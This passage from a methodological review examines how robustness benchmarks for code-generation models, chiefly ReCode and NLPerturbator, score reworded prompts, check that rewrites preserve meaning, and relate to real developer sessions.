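Results on HumanEval are closer to ReCode's setting. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, sent each of the 164 original prompts to GPT-4o ten times at its default settings. On average, 88.6% of answers passed. The model passed all ten runs on 75% of tasks and none on 3.7%, so on about one task in five, identical prompts produced both correct and incorrect programs. If the ten runs had been ten rewordings, RP would be 75% and RD about 15%.

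The size of this effect can differ between models with the same average pass rate. Suppose two models each pass 80% of the time and neither is sensitive to wording. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 0.8 chance of passing on every task. A five-variant RP would be 80% for the first model and about 33% for the second. The worst-case rule therefore lowers the score of any model that often solves a task but does not do so reliably.

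Greedy decoding avoids most of this problem, but it works less well for models behind a commercial interface. Thureck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues that ran five models with settings meant to make them deterministic. Accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests still varied by up to 15% between runs.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token even when another is almost as probable. A very small edit can then change which token is ahead, and the rest of the program follows from that choice. The resulting failure depends on the prompt, but a different harmless edit might have led the model to pass the same task. The past-tense result, with six tasks lost and six gained, looks more like this general sensitivity to small edits than like harm caused by the past tense.

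Other studies apply the worst-case rule to randomly sampled outputs. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*. They describe their approach as greedy, but they list a temperature of 0.2, and any temperature above zero leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. Their scripts generate five versions of every change, including changes that produce the same text every time.

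Identical prompts can lower a worst-case pass rate because the model's output varies between attempts and all five must pass. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, it will fail at least one of five identical attempts in 41% of cases. Rabbi and colleagues note this variation but conclude that identical prompts do not affect their results. The effect may be small at a temperature as low as 0.2, but their scores don't measure it.

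A worst-case score from a sampling model therefore needs a matched baseline. The researcher runs the original prompt as many times as there are variants, with the same settings, and counts a task as solved only if every run passes. Suppose GPT-4o had solved 70% of tasks under all of ten rewordings. The RD would be 21% relative to its average pass rate of 88.6%, but about 7% relative to the 75% of tasks that it solved on all ten runs of the original prompt. Only the smaller drop could count as evidence about the effect of rewording.

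Researchers have used versions of this control outside ReCode. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests MASTER, an automated attack that rewrites mathematics questions until a model gets them wrong. As a control, the researchers asked the original questions as many times as MASTER had queried the model. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, but MASTER raised it more in every setting. The researchers also ran each successful rewrite five more times, and the models kept failing at a high rate, so those failures were not due to chance in a single run.

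*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) sampled ten programs at temperature 0.8 for each original prompt and ten for each altered one. The study graded each program for correctness and security, and corrected for the large number of comparisons because some of many tests will look significant by chance. After this correction, every combination of model and programming language still had some categories of security weakness in which at least one edit had a significant effect. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise runs coding agents repeatedly on both the original repository and the altered ones.

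Repeated runs can also identify the tasks that a rewrite makes harder. Thureck and colleagues had a small open model from Mistral AI rewrite the HumanEval docstrings to make them clearer. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 88.6% to 74.8%, and the number of tasks it failed on all ten runs rose from six (3.7%) to thirty (18.3%). Chance alone would very rarely produce so many tasks with ten failures out of ten. The rewritten docstrings caused the drop, although the rewriting model may also have changed the requirements in some of them.

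### Other ways to score the same answers

The worst case is one of several ways to summarise results on variants, and the choice can matter as much as the data. Take four tasks with five variants each:

| Task | Original prompt | Variants solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 5 of 5 |
| B | Pass | 4 of 5 |
| C | Pass | 1 of 5 |
| D | Fail | 3 of 5 |

The nominal pass rate is 75%. Only task A passes under every variant, so RP is 25% and RD is 67%. Across all tasks, 13 of the 20 variants pass, which gives an average of 65% and a relative drop of 13%. If a task counts as solved when at least three of its five variants pass, then A, B and D count, and the score stays at 75%.

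Rabbi and colleagues report both the worst case and the three-out-of-five rule, which they call the partial case. On Java tasks with rewritten docstrings, the pass rate of Magicoder, an open code model, fell from a nominal 63% to 42% in the worst case and 56% in the partial case. A Qwen code model's rate fell from 55% to 27% and 47%, respectively. Allowing a model to fail two of the five variants removes between half and three-quarters of the apparent drop.

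The partial-case score is also biased, because it is a majority vote. A model that solves each variant with a probability of 0.8 will solve at least three of five in 94% of cases, but with a probability of 0.3 it will do so in 16%. The vote therefore raises scores on tasks the model usually solves and lowers them on tasks it usually fails. The partial-case rate can exceed the nominal pass rate, which comes from one attempt per task. On Java tasks with changed layout, the Qwen model had a nominal rate of 77% and a partial-case rate of 81%. Rabbi and colleagues interpret slight improvements like this as a hint that rewording a prompt can help, but a majority vote would produce some of them even if rewording had no effect.

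An average over variants has neither bias. Adding variants makes it more precise without pushing it up or down, so it allows a fairer comparison between a family with ten variants and one with 38. If the variants resemble what people write, it also estimates a user's chance of success with one reworded prompt. However, it can hide a consistent failure. If a model always fails when the indentation uses tabs but solves the other nine layout variants, its average is 90%, which looks like ordinary noise, while its worst-case score for that task is zero.

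Reporting losses and gains separately, instead of their sum in RR, helps distinguish harm from random changes in which tasks pass. With one variant per task and one attempt at each prompt, chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so a clear excess of losses points to harm from the rewording. The comparison works less well with many variants, because one failure among 38 variants is enough for a loss, one success is enough for a gain, and both counts grow as variants are added.

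Some studies compare a model's programs with one another, so they can include tasks that have no unit tests, which make up most of what programmers ask for. *Code Roulette* (2025) describes a pipeline that first generates several programs from the unchanged prompt as a reference set. It then alters a growing share of the prompt, generates more programs and measures their average distance from the reference set on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences among the reference programs provide a baseline for run-to-run variation. Distance doesn't measure correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake under every wording appears perfectly consistent.

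## How is it checked that a rewritten prompt still asks for the same thing?

A failure on a rewritten prompt counts against a model only if the rewrite did not change the task. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on rewritten repositories, gives an exact standard for complete programs. Under this standard, a change to code is semantics-preserving if, on every possible input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same exception, has the same external effects, and halts whenever the original halts.

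Two English descriptions ask for the same function if a competent reader would write programs from them that behave alike, but readers differ, so there is no fixed standard. Researchers have therefore relied on similarity scores and on ratings from people or other language models. When the rewritten part is code, they can also run tests.

### Ratings by programmers

Wang and colleagues recruited software engineers online, screened them with a strict coding interview, defined each rating for them and ran trial rounds. They then randomly drew 150 pairs of a prompt and its variant, 100 from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval, and five annotators rated every pair. A rating of 0 meant that the variant totally changed the prompt's meaning, 0.5 that it slightly changed it, and 1 that it preserved it exactly. The average was 0.92 on both benchmarks, and at least three of the five annotators chose 1 for 90%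 of pairs.

A 90% pass rate on 150 pairs means that about 15 failed the vote. From sampling error alone, the true share of altered variants could be from about 6% to 16%.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the annotators agreed with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators, and P_e is the rate expected by chance given how often they used each rating. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For ratings of meaning, kappa was 0.66 on HumanEval and 0.46 on MBPP. Annotators probably agreed on MBPP more often than the lower kappa suggests. If they gave a 1 nine times out of ten and always used the same second rating otherwise, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 would correspond to about 90% agreement.

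The study's design is a bigger problem than its kappa. The 150 pairs cover 28 kinds of change, or about five pairs per kind, which is too few to tell whether one kind is faulty. Extra blank lines can hardly change what a docstring asks for, so the variants that changed the meaning are probably concentrated in a few kinds. The ratings also weren't used to filter the variants, since Wang and colleagues describe no step that removed the ones their annotators rejected.

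The annotators also saw the original next to the variant, while a model sees only the variant. The task `find_char_long` asks for words that "are at least 4 characters long in a string". In the published synonym variant, the words "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". Someone who has just read the original can easily work out what this ungrammatical sentence means, but without the original, "chain" could suggest a linked list or some other sequence. The function's name and the worked examples, which ReCode leaves intact in a docstring variant, still point to the right answer. Whether the variant asks for the same function depends on how far the examples can make up for the unclear wording, and an annotator could reasonably give it 0.5 or 1.

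A stricter check would be to show programmers only the rewritten prompt, have them write the function, and run the unit tests on their code. This takes far more work than rating the prompt.

### Similarity scores

Wang and colleagues backed up the ratings with two automatic measures. For docstrings and function names, they used a sentence transformer, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They compared the lists for the original and rewritten text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Docstring variants averaged 0.93 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, and function names averaged about 0.8 on both.

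These averages are a poor guide to whether the task has changed. On MBPP, synonym substitution scored 0.84, stray or missing spaces 0.86 and keyboard typos 0.89. Synonym substitution, such as replacing "string" with "chain", therefore scores close to a typo, although readers can usually correct a typo and may not be able to recover the original word from a synonym. The measure is also erratic on short texts. Changing `intersperse` to `intErspErse` gave a similarity of 0.21, while changing `has_close_elements` to `has_ClosE_Elements` gave 1.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of surrounding words.

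Wang and colleagues checked partial code with CodeBLEU, a similarity score for programs, and separately reported the parts that compare syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. The averages for the syntax and layout families were between 0.92 and 1.00. Inserting dead code scored lowest, at 0.72 for syntax and 0.67 for data flow on MBPP. They expected this, because a dead loop adds structure without changing behaviour.

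A low CodeBLEU score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a variant is faulty, and a high one doesn't show that it is equivalent, since replacing `<` with `<=` can make a program wrong while changing almost none of it. Both measures can be used to pick out variants for a person to check, but neither is enough to confirm equivalence.

### A language model as judge

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, checked every variant instead of a sample. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rewrite the 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Some variants use vaguer words, some contain typos and formatting noise, and some are deliberately under-specified by removing one of the original requirements. Only the first two kinds are supposed to ask for the same thing as the original.

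A different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, judged whether each of the 3,651 variants followed the rule for its type. For formatting variants, the rule allowed only added typographical or formatting noise. The judge accepted 99% to 100% of the vague-wording and formatting variants, but only 89% of the under-specified variants on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench. Three researchers then independently rated a sample of 100 variants and settled disagreements by majority vote. They agreed with the judge on 97% of the compliance verdicts.

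That 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the sample held equal numbers of each type from each benchmark, and the researchers accepted about as many variants as the judge did, a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with them about 95% of the time. Measuring how well a judge catches bad variants requires knowing how many it saw and how many of those it rejected, and an overall agreement rate gives neither number. Akli and colleagues had also revised their rewriting instructions until the judge's compliance scores passed 85% for every type, so the judge's score was partly a target.

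One of the paper's printed examples shows what the judge could miss. The LiveCodeBench problem gives two integers, n and k, and asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of n distinct positive integers in which no two elements sum to k. For n = 5 and k = 4, the answer is 18, from 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The formatting variant misspells "integers", as intended, but it also omits the k after "that sum to", and its last sentence starts over before it reaches the array's length.

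The task may still be solvable, because a careful reader could recover the k from the term "k-avoiding" and the worked examples. But the variant drops a quantity from a condition, and the rule for formatting variants forbids losing content. The judge accepted at least 99% of variants of this type, so either it accepted this one or the example is among the 1% or less that it rejected.

The vague-wording variant of the same problem has a subtler fault, because it changes "distinct positive integers" to "different positive numbers". Read literally, the new wording allows fractions, and then there is no smallest sum because the numbers can always be made smaller. Most programmers would assume whole numbers anyway, and a model might too, but the change still breaks the rule that this type of variant must preserve every explicit constraint.

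### Running the tests before and after

Researchers can check finished code without judging its meaning by using differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for any difference in behaviour. Mahmud and colleagues used it on 14 changes, including swapped `if` and `else` branches, renamed local variables and several kinds of dead code, in three Python projects with large test suites.

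| Project | What it does | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 12,994 |
| sqlfluff | Checks SQL code for style and errors | 10,060 |
| xarray | Arrays with labelled dimensions | 19,917 |

Each of the 14 changes was applied separately, everywhere it could apply, so that any difference in test results could be traced to a specific change. The full test suite was then run, and each result was compared with the result on the untouched project. None of the roughly 43,000 tests changed its outcome under any of the changes.

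Mahmud and colleagues note that this is not a proof, because a test suite can't reveal a difference in code it never runs. They also did not rerun the tests on every variant in their experiments, each of which combines three changes. They argue that if each change preserves behaviour, so does a sequence of them. The argument is valid, but each change has to preserve behaviour in all the code they rewrote, including projects such as matplotlib and Ansible that were not among the three they checked.

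Much of the assurance comes from rules that limit where a change may be made. Swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers but not for strings, since `"a" + "b"` and `"b" + "a"` differ. Python code rarely states its types, so the script infers them and swaps only if it can establish that both sides are of a safe type. It also doesn't insert unused variables into a function that inspects its own list of variables. If the script can't tell from the code whether a rule's condition holds, it makes no change there. Mahmud and colleagues explain that a rewriter for short functions needs much less of this checking, because all the relevant code is visible. In a repository, one variant may alter thousands of places, so a rare case where a rule fails will eventually come up.

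The same method would be weaker with HumanEval's own tests. There are about ten per task, and some wrong programs pass them, so some faulty rewrites would pass too. The method can't check a docstring at all, because there is nothing to run.

### Code that stops halfway

Rewritten partial code still asks for the same thing as the original if the same remainder, apart from any renamed variables, would complete both versions correctly. They can't be compared by running them, because half a function returns nothing.

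Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop can change what the prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues print the `while` variant of `remove_Occ` twice. The main-text version, shown earlier, increments the counter at the end of the loop body, but the appendix version stops at the `break` and omits the increment.

With the original prompt, a model can go straight to removing the last occurrence of the character. With the appendix version, it must first notice that the loop is unfinished and add the missing increment. Otherwise, the call `remove_Occ("hello","l")` compares "h" with "l" forever. A good programmer would spot the problem, and a correct completion exists, but the task is different from the original one, so a model's failure isn't clean evidence of sensitivity to notation.

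Always adding the increment doesn't solve the problem. The HumanEval task `sum_squares` loops over a list, squaring the entries at some positions and cubing those at others. The partial code ends inside the loop, after the squaring branch, and the reference solution continues with an `elif` for the cubing branch. If a rewrite puts `i = i + 1` after the last visible line of the loop, an `elif` can no longer follow, and any later use of `lst[i]` picks out the next entry. Leaving the increment out also changes the code that remains to be written, because the model then has to supply the increment.

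Mahmud and colleagues' version of this rewrite, made for whole repositories, avoids the difficulty. It fetches the next item at the top of the loop, before the body runs, so if the code were cut off further down, the rest of the body would be the same as before the rewrite.

The dead-code variant of `remove_Occ` shown earlier has a worse fault because its copied `break` is outside any loop. Pixee's *Removed break or continue statement out of loop*, the documentation for an automatic code-repair tool, explains that this is a syntax error in Python. Putting the `break` under `if False` doesn't help, because Python checks the syntax of the whole function before running any of it. The model can only add text after the prompt, so no continuation can make the function run. Every model must therefore fail, and the benchmark counts each failure as a lack of robustness.

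Wang and colleagues require rewritten partial code to be syntactically correct. It is unclear how many of the released variants break that rule, but the script copies a nearby statement into the dead block, so the fault could recur wherever it copies a `break` to a place outside a loop. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 57.1% of MBPP's partial-code tasks before the rewriting and 5.5% under all five dead-code variants. Some unknown part of that drop may come from prompts that nobody could complete.

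A script could find these cases with little effort by joining each rewritten first half to the second half of the reference solution, updating any renamed variables, and running the unit tests. A person would then have to decide whether each variant that fails is broken or only needs a different ending. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a test in their validation.

### Audits and corrections

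No published correction seems to exist. Wang and colleagues' page for the ReCode code and data on Amazon's research site, last updated on 28 March 2024, mentions none. A listing of their GitHub repository shows no numbered releases and four pull requests, none of them merged and all from a bot that updates software dependencies.

Rewrites need checking because changes meant to preserve meaning sometimes alter it. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tried to improve defect detection tools by showing them several equivalent versions of each function. They found 28 publications describing 94 supposedly meaning-preserving code changes, and implemented 39 from the four publications whose shared code they chose to reuse. They applied these to Devign, a dataset of C functions labelled as vulnerable or not, and inspected up to 20 rewritten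 functions per change by hand. Of the 39 changes, 23 altered what the code did.

That result doesn't transfer directly to ReCode, which rewrites short Python functions with its own adapted scripts. A change failed the audit even if it went wrong on only some functions, so 23 out of 39 is not the share of rewritten functions that were wrong. But the 94 changes include kinds that ReCode uses, such as adding dead code (in 12 of the publications) and converting `for` loops to `while` loops (in nine). The label "semantic-preserving" in a paper describes what a change is meant to do, and a script that worked on one dataset may fail on another.

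Researchers sometimes knowingly use a looser definition of equivalence. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) includes a change that keeps a program's normal behaviour but alters how it handles errors. That change would not qualify under the definition of Mahmud and colleagues, which treats exceptions as part of a program's behaviour. For this reason, when they wrap code in an error handler, the handler re-raises every exception it catches.

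A check can also be part of the rewriting. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes a search for the combination of changes that most misleads a clone detector, a model that decides whether two programs do the same thing. The search returns a variant only if an equivalence checker accepts it. This screens each result instead of estimating an average error rate from a sample, but it depends heavily on the checker. If the checker accepts a variant that behaves differently from the original, the detector will correctly label the two programs as different, and the search will count that as a successful attack.

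### A few bad variants in a worst-case score

ReCode's Robust Pass has the same weakness, because a model that fails any one variant fails the whole task. If the annotators' figure of 90% is right, one variant in ten asks for something different from the original prompt. With five variants per task and independent errors, 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of tasks would contain at least one such variant.

A model may still pass on an altered variant by relying on the worked examples. Suppose a model is perfectly robust to every valid rewording, and each variant independently has a 10% chance of being altered. If the model fails on all altered variants, its Robust Drop over five variants is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If it fails on half of them, the drop is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). An average over the same variants would fall by only 10% or 5%. The Robust Drop would be smaller if the alterations were concentrated in a few tasks.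 If the same tenth of tasks accounted for all the altered variants, because the meaning of their descriptions was easily changed, the drop could not exceed 10%.

If each of the 38 docstring variants independently had a 10% chance of being altered in meaning, 98% of tasks would have at least one altered variant. Most of these altered variants can't have made their tasks unsolvable, because CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 HumanEval tasks from the original prompts and 21, or 42% as many, under every docstring variant. If variants that make a task unsolvable occur independently, they can be at most about 2.3% of the total, since 0.977³⁸ is about 0.41. The annotators' 10% also includes variants that they judged only slightly changed.

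But by the same calculation, one unsolvable variant in 44 would be enough to produce the entire docstring drop, even if the model handled every valid rewording perfectly.

Random capital letters alone cut CodeGen-16B-mono's solved tasks from 50 to 29, even though a docstring that begins "WriTe a fUnctiOn" still asks for the same thing, except in the rare task where the case of a word matters. So the model is sensitive to harmless changes in the text, and bad data cannot explain every drop in performance. For synonyms and dead code, the published examples include doubtful or broken variants, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from sensitivity and how much from bad data.

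Rating every variant would show which ones still ask for the same thing, but HumanEval's 15,744 variants would need 78,720 ratings with five annotators each. An audit of one model could be much smaller, because only the failures lower its worst-case score. For each task that the model solved in its original form but not after rewriting, annotators could read the variants it failed. They would also need to see some solved variants, without knowing which were which, because an audit of failures alone could only raise the score.

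## Do the rewritten prompts resemble what programmers write?

A rewritten prompt can ask for the same function as the original in a form few programmers would type. For example, one of ReCode's published variants begins "WriTe a fUnctiOn to find All woRds", which is still readable. A rewrite can also look natural but change the task by leaving out a requirement, as programmers often do.

Naturalness matters most when a score is supposed to predict how often a model will fail its users. Suppose a model's pass rate is p₀ on clean prompts and pᵢ on prompts with one kind of change, such as a typo, and that a share wᵢ of real prompts contains that change. If no prompt contains more than one change, the pass rate in everyday use is lower than p₀ by

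$$\sum_i w_i\,(p_0 - p_i)$$

A change that halves the pass rate but never occurs in practice adds nothing to this sum. ReCode and its successors measure pᵢ but have no data on wᵢ. Their developers have asked people whether a change looks natural, which shows at most whether wᵢ is close to zero.

### Ratings of ReCode's variants

Wang and colleagues shuffled 150 original prompts together with 150 variants and showed each prompt to five annotators who knew Python. The annotators rated a prompt 0 if it was not natural, 0.5 if it could appear in practice but rarely, and 1 if it was natural. The originals averaged 0.92 on both benchmarks. The variants averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP.

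Most of the drop came from simulated typing errors, such as wrong keys, swapped letters and random capitals. The averages understate how odd these errors looked because they cover all kinds of change, including blank lines and tabs, which probably look normal to most programmers. If half of the HumanEval variants were as natural as the originals, the other half would have averaged 0.58, which is close to "possible but rare".

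Random capitals are much more frequent than the other typos. Wang and colleagues kept the library's default rate for them, although most annotators rated the result 0.5. At that rate, the `remove_Occ` description would contain about 28 misplaced capitals. Random capitals were also among the most damaging docstring changes, so they have a large influence on the docstring score even though most annotators considered them rare.

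Some of the code changes are also doubtful, such as renaming variables to `VAR_0` or `z5`, though Wang and colleagues call these names plausible. Programmers sometimes disable a block with `if False:` while debugging, but ReCode's loops that run zero times are harder to explain.

The annotators often disagreed, with Fleiss' kappa for the variants averaging 0.36 for naturalness and 0.52 for meaning. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but 0.36 is only "fair" on the usual scale. They attribute the disagreement to differing preferences for code. Annotators probably also imagined different situations when judging whether something could "appear in practice", since a colleague's finished docstring and a hurried note to a coding assistant contain different mistakes.

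### Asking programmers which changes occur

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that robustness tests mostly use random changes that may never happen in practice. They collected 43 papers on the robustness of language models and used these and their own experience to draw up 25 categories of change to a plain-language description. They then surveyed practitioners, recruited partly through contacts at Microsoft, Ericsson, Morgan Stanley and Huawei. Of the 57 people who replied, the 52 who had used language models to generate code saw an example of each category and said whether it could occur in real use.

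Eighteen categories passed. Support ranged from 96.2% for replacing a word with a synonym to exactly 50.0% for repeating a word or swapping two neighbouring words, so the weakest two had half the votes and not a majority. The respondents rejected the other seven:

- inserting a synonym next to the original word
- attaching a web address
- attaching an irrelevant question
- replacing a character with a random one
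- three ways of scrambling the letters within a word.

More than 70% said no to the random replacement and to each kind of scrambling, all of which earlier robustness studies had used. Synonym insertion is one of ReCode's ten docstring changes.

Most respondents (86.5%) thought that several kinds of change could occur in one prompt. They suggested 80 different combinations, and Chen, Li and colleagues kept the three that came up more than five times. Each combines a wrong key press with an extra space, a doubled letter or a missing letter.

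The survey measured whether people found a change believable, not how often it happens. Respondents would say yes to a typo that appears in one prompt in a thousand as well as to one that appears in every third prompt. Only 57 people replied, and 34 of them lived in Asia, which may affect their views on grammar mistakes in English.

### Checking the generated prompts by hand

Even a realistic category of change can produce unrealistic prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues wrote a program, also called NLPerturbator, that applies all 18 categories and three combinations to HumanEval and to 427 checked MBPP tasks, making at least one change per prompt. Two of them read every variant, more than 12,000 in all, and labelled whether the intended change had been made to the plain-language part (effectiveness) and whether the variant was natural. On average, 94.0% of the HumanEval variants were effective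 and 86.6% were natural, compared with 96.7% and 91.8% for MBPP.

Synonym substitution, the category with the most support in the survey, had the worst result. The program took its synonyms from WordNet, as ReCode does, and only 21.3% of the HumanEval variants and 41.2% of the MBPP variants looked natural. In one variant, "odd", meaning not divisible by two, became "queer". Programmers do vary their vocabulary, but they choose words that fit the context, which a dictionary lookup can't do.

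Chen, Li and colleagues rewrote every variant that failed either check. The averages imply that at least 1,200 variants needed this. The corrected sets are called HumanEval-R and MBPP-R. The two raters agreed far better than ReCode's annotators, with a kappa of 0.74, but they had designed the categories themselves and were likely to share a view of them. Neither label directly records whether the variant still describes the same function, which matters because dropping a preposition or turning "are sorted" into "sort", as two of the categories do, can make a requirement unclear.

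### What plausible changes cost

The experiments used six open models from 2022 and 2023: InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. The largest has 15.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and Chen, Li and colleagues used these programs to estimate pass@1. They measured the drop in pass@1 as a share of pass@1 on the original prompts. Robust Drop has the same form, but it uses the worst case over several variants of each task, while they used the ordinary pass rate on one variant.

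The table gives the share of variants that looked natural before any correction and the average pass@1 of the six models on the corrected sets.

| Change | Natural, HumanEval (%) | Natural, MBPP (%) | Pass@1, HumanEval (%) | Pass@1, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | – | – | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Extra space between words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| Extra space inside a word | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.0 | 46.6 |
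| Repeated word | 92.1 | 99.5 | 31.0 | 47.0 |
| Repeated letter | 92.1 | 99.1 | 30.8 | 46.4 |
| Missing letter | 98.8 | 99.5 | 30.7 | 46.3 |
| Missing preposition | 98.2 | 98.8 | 31.0 | 45.9 |
| Missing "a" or "the" | 98.8 | 100.0 | 31.2 | 47.0 |
| Missing space | 97.6 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 46.8 |
| Wrong key | 90.9 | 94.6 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Extra capital letter | 98.2 | 98.6 | 31.5 | 47.1 |
| "Replace" for "replaces", or the reverse | 98.8 | 99.5 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
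| Active for passive, or the reverse | 67.1 | 67.9 | 31.7 | 45.3 |
| Wrong part of speech | 79.3 | 90.6 | 31.3 | 46.2 |
| Synonym | 21.3 | 41.2 | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Swapped letters | 97.0 | 99.8 | 30.8 | 46.7 |
| Swapped words | 68.3 | 76.4 | 31.2 | 46.5 |
| Rephrased sentence | 85.4 | 81.0 | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Instruction turned into a question | 60.4 | 94.2 | 30.3 | 44.2 |
| Extra space and wrong key | 91.5 | 96.5 | 31.4 | 46.2 |
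| Repeated letter and wrong key | 92.7 | 96.3 | 30.9 | 45.7 |
| Missing letter and wrong key | 94.5 | 95.8 | 30.2 | 45.5 |

The paper gives averages of 18.3% and 27.7% for synonyms, but these must be misprints, because its figures for the six models average 31.2% and 46.3%.

The abstract reports drops of "4.8% to 6.1% on average" and up to 21.2%. Those averages cover only prompts whose instruction was turned into a question, with 4.8% on HumanEval and 6.1% on MBPP. Across all 21 kinds of change, average pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP, relative drops of about 3% and 2%. The 21.2% is InCoder's drop on MBPP prompts turned into questions, where its pass@1 fell from 19.7% to 15.6%.

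These drops are much smaller than ReCode's, but the two studies differ in nearly everything that affects the size of a drop. NLPerturbator made lighter changes, corrected the bad ones, and reported an average, while ReCode scores the worst of up to 38 variants. For example, adding one or a few random capitals barely lowered the six models' scores in NLPerturbator. ReCode capitalised about a third of the letters and required a model to solve all five variants, and CodeGen-16B-mono then failed 21 of the 50 tasks it had solved. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the number of capitals, the scoring or the models.

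Even when the average effect is small, there can be individual failures that would annoy a user. StarCoder's code correctly counted the distinct characters in a string regardless of case, but when the word "it" appeared twice in the description, the code ignored the requirement about case.

The question form also shows that naturalness depends on where a person is writing. "Can you write a python function to…" is an ordinary message to a chat assistant but a very odd docstring. Five of the six models had no training in following instructions and were built mainly to continue code, which rarely contains such questions. WizardCoder, which did have that training, scored about the same on HumanEval questions as on the originals (44.0% and 43.9%) and lost one point on MBPP. One model is only weak evidence, but nearly all the assistants that programmers use in 2026 have been trained on conversations,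 so the drop on questions, the largest in the study, is also the least likely to carry over to them.

### Paraphrasing real documentation

HumanEval and MBPP descriptions were written for a test, whereas Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, used the documentation of 892 existing Java methods. They asked GitHub Copilot to write each method from its description, then paraphrased the descriptions in three ways: by hand, with PEGASUS (a language model that can reword text), and by translating the text into French and back. The handwritten paraphrases are probably as natural as any in this literature, since a person wrote each one as a whole sentence.

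Copilot produced different code after a rewording for 408 of the 892 methods (46%), but most of those differences did not change whether the code passed its tests. Its code passed for 112 methods with the original wording, for 122 with the paraphrase, and for 136 with at least one of the two. So 98 methods passed with both, 14 only with the original and 24 only with the paraphrase. The study reports the 38 methods whose outcome changed as 28% of the 136. ReCode's Robust Relative would divide by all 892 methods, which gives 4%.

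Paraphrasing did no harm overall, since Copilot gained ten methods. Mastropaolo and colleagues submitted each description only once for each version of the surrounding code. Some of the 408 differences, and some of the 38 changed outcomes, could have appeared if they had sent the same description twice, as GPT-4o's mixed results on identical prompts suggest. The Copilot study shows that a developer's choice of words can determine whether a suggestion works, but the effect of wording can't be separated from chance in its results. Copilot has also changed a great deal since 2023.

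### Unnatural changes as stress tests

A test can be useful without being realistic. Engineers load a beam far beyond its expected use to find out where it breaks. Similarly, if a failure occurs once in ten thousand ordinary prompts, exaggerated changes may expose it in a few hundred. A person can easily understand "WriTe a fUnctiOn", so a model that fails on it may be relying on surface features of the text. Judgements of naturalness also depend on who makes them. One of NLPerturbator's respondents pointed out that users may have a poor command of English. Dictation software and copying from a PDF can also split or join words in ways that look absurd to a rater.

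This is a good argument for running such tests, but a weaker one for using their results to predict how models handle ordinary prompts. Engineers can learn about ordinary use from an overloaded beam because they know how load relates to failure, and nobody has published the equivalent curve for capital letters or typos in prompts. It would be easy enough to measure by applying the same change to 1%, 5%, 15% and 35% of letters and checking whether the pass rate falls steadily or drops sharply at some point. If it falls steadily, results from the harsh version give some indication of the effect of the mild one.

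Until then, it would be better to report results for plausible and implausible changes separately, so that a variant nobody would write can't determine a task's score.

### Requests in real coding sessions

Direct evidence of what developers type has been available since 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The sessions come from developers who worked in public repositories and had opted in to a logging tool, Entire.io. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 user prompts from almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code.

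Few of these prompts resemble a HumanEval task. Only 12.1% asked mainly for new code, while 18.2% asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, 12.6% were about git and 12.1% were about debugging. Sessions typically ran over several turns. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

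Baumann and colleagues also sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects details along the way. Another type, the "vague requester", leaves the task underspecified and lets the agent decide. Benchmarks usually give complete instructions at the start, and rewriting them without changing their meaning leaves them complete. ReCode and NLPerturbator therefore cannot measure how models handle incomplete requests, which may be the most important difference between real prompts and benchmark prompts.

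If a typo leads the model to write the wrong function in a multi-turn session, the developer will often notice and say so, and the second attempt may succeed. A one-shot benchmark records this as a failure. The user still loses time, but if they notice the mistake, they lose less than a reader would infer from the score. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions into test tasks in which a simulated user gives corrections based on the original conversation, so the model has a chance to recover.

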